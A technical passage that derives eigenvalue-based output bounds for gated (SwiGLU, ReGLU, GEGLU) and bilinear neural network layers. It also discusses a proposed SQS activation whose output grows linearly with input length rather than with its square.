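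One can still get a bound from a single eigenvalue. Let Mₐ = ½cₐ(wₐvₐᵀ + vₐwₐᵀ) be the symmetric matrix of hidden unit a. It has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. Let Mₐ⁺ be its positive part, which keeps the positive eigenvalue and sets the other to zero. Since the gate lies between 0 and 1,

gₐ(x) · xᵀMₐx ≤ max(0, xᵀMₐx) ≤ xᵀMₐ⁺x.

Adding up the units gives, for every input of length at most r,

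y(x) ≤ r² · λ_max(Σₐ Mₐ⁺).

Using the negative parts in the same way limits how far y can fall below zero. The positive parts have a simple form. If ŵₐ and v̂ₐ are wₐ and vₐ rescaled to length 1, then

Mₐ⁺ = ¼|cₐ|‖wₐ‖‖vₐ‖ · (ŵₐ ± v̂ₐ)(ŵₐ ± v̂ₐ)ᵀ,

with a plus sign if cₐ is positive and a minus sign if it is negative. Forming the sum takes about as much work as forming Q_u. The bound also covers the ReGLU and GEGLU layers from the first section, whose gates lie between 0 and 1 too.

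For the two cancelling units, with w and v perpendicular and of length 1, the bound is ½r², which the maximum output approaches as r grows. For the earlier example y = x₁² + 2x₁x₂, the bound is 1.71r², compared with 1.62r² for the bilinear layer. The SwiGLU version multiplies both terms by sigmoid(x₁), so its maximum output also approaches 1.62r² for long inputs, but is about 1.14 for unit inputs.

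The bounds are looser for wide layers. Suppose a layer has many inputs and four hidden units per input, each wₐ and vₐ is a random unit vector, and each cₐ is randomly 1 or −1. By random-matrix theory, the largest eigenvalue of Q_u is about 3.0 and that of the positive parts is about 4.5. The worst SwiGLU output along u is then between 1.5r² and 4.5r². No one appears to have computed this interval for a trained model.

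The product bound and the unit-by-unit sum are still valid upper bounds on the whole output vector for SwiGLU, because a gate can only shrink a unit's output. The flattening bounds are not valid, because every interaction matrix can be zero while the output is nonzero, as the cancelling units show.

### An activation that limits growth

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, propose a layer between the two designs. It computes P((Wx) ⊙ SQS(Vx)), and with their settings

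SQS(z) = (z − 0.01 · sign(z)) / (1 + 0.5|z|).

For small z this is close to z, apart from a tiny jump at zero, so the layer is nearly bilinear. For large z it levels off at 2 or −2. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, its most important eigenvectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer. The new layer's test loss on MNIST was 0.083, compared with 0.143 for the bilinear layer, though their accuracies were almost the same (97.85% and 97.80%). On short stories the losses were 1.902 for SQS, 1.904 for SwiGLU and 1.907 for the bilinear layer. These are too close to rank the layers.

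Abohwo and Mosen don't give an output bound, but one follows from the formula. For |z| of at least 0.01, SQS(z) is z times a factor between 0 and 1, so the positive-part bound applies, with a small allowance for entries closer to zero. And since |SQS(z)| never exceeds 2,

‖f(x)‖ ≤ 2 · σ(P) · σ(W) · ‖x‖.

This bound grows in proportion to the input's length instead of its square. In a stack of such layers, overestimating one layer's output bound by 10% therefore raises the final bound by 10%, whereas in a bilinear stack each later layer squares that factor of 1.1. However, the layer is no longer a polynomial, and the eigenvalues of Q_u no longer give its exact maximum.
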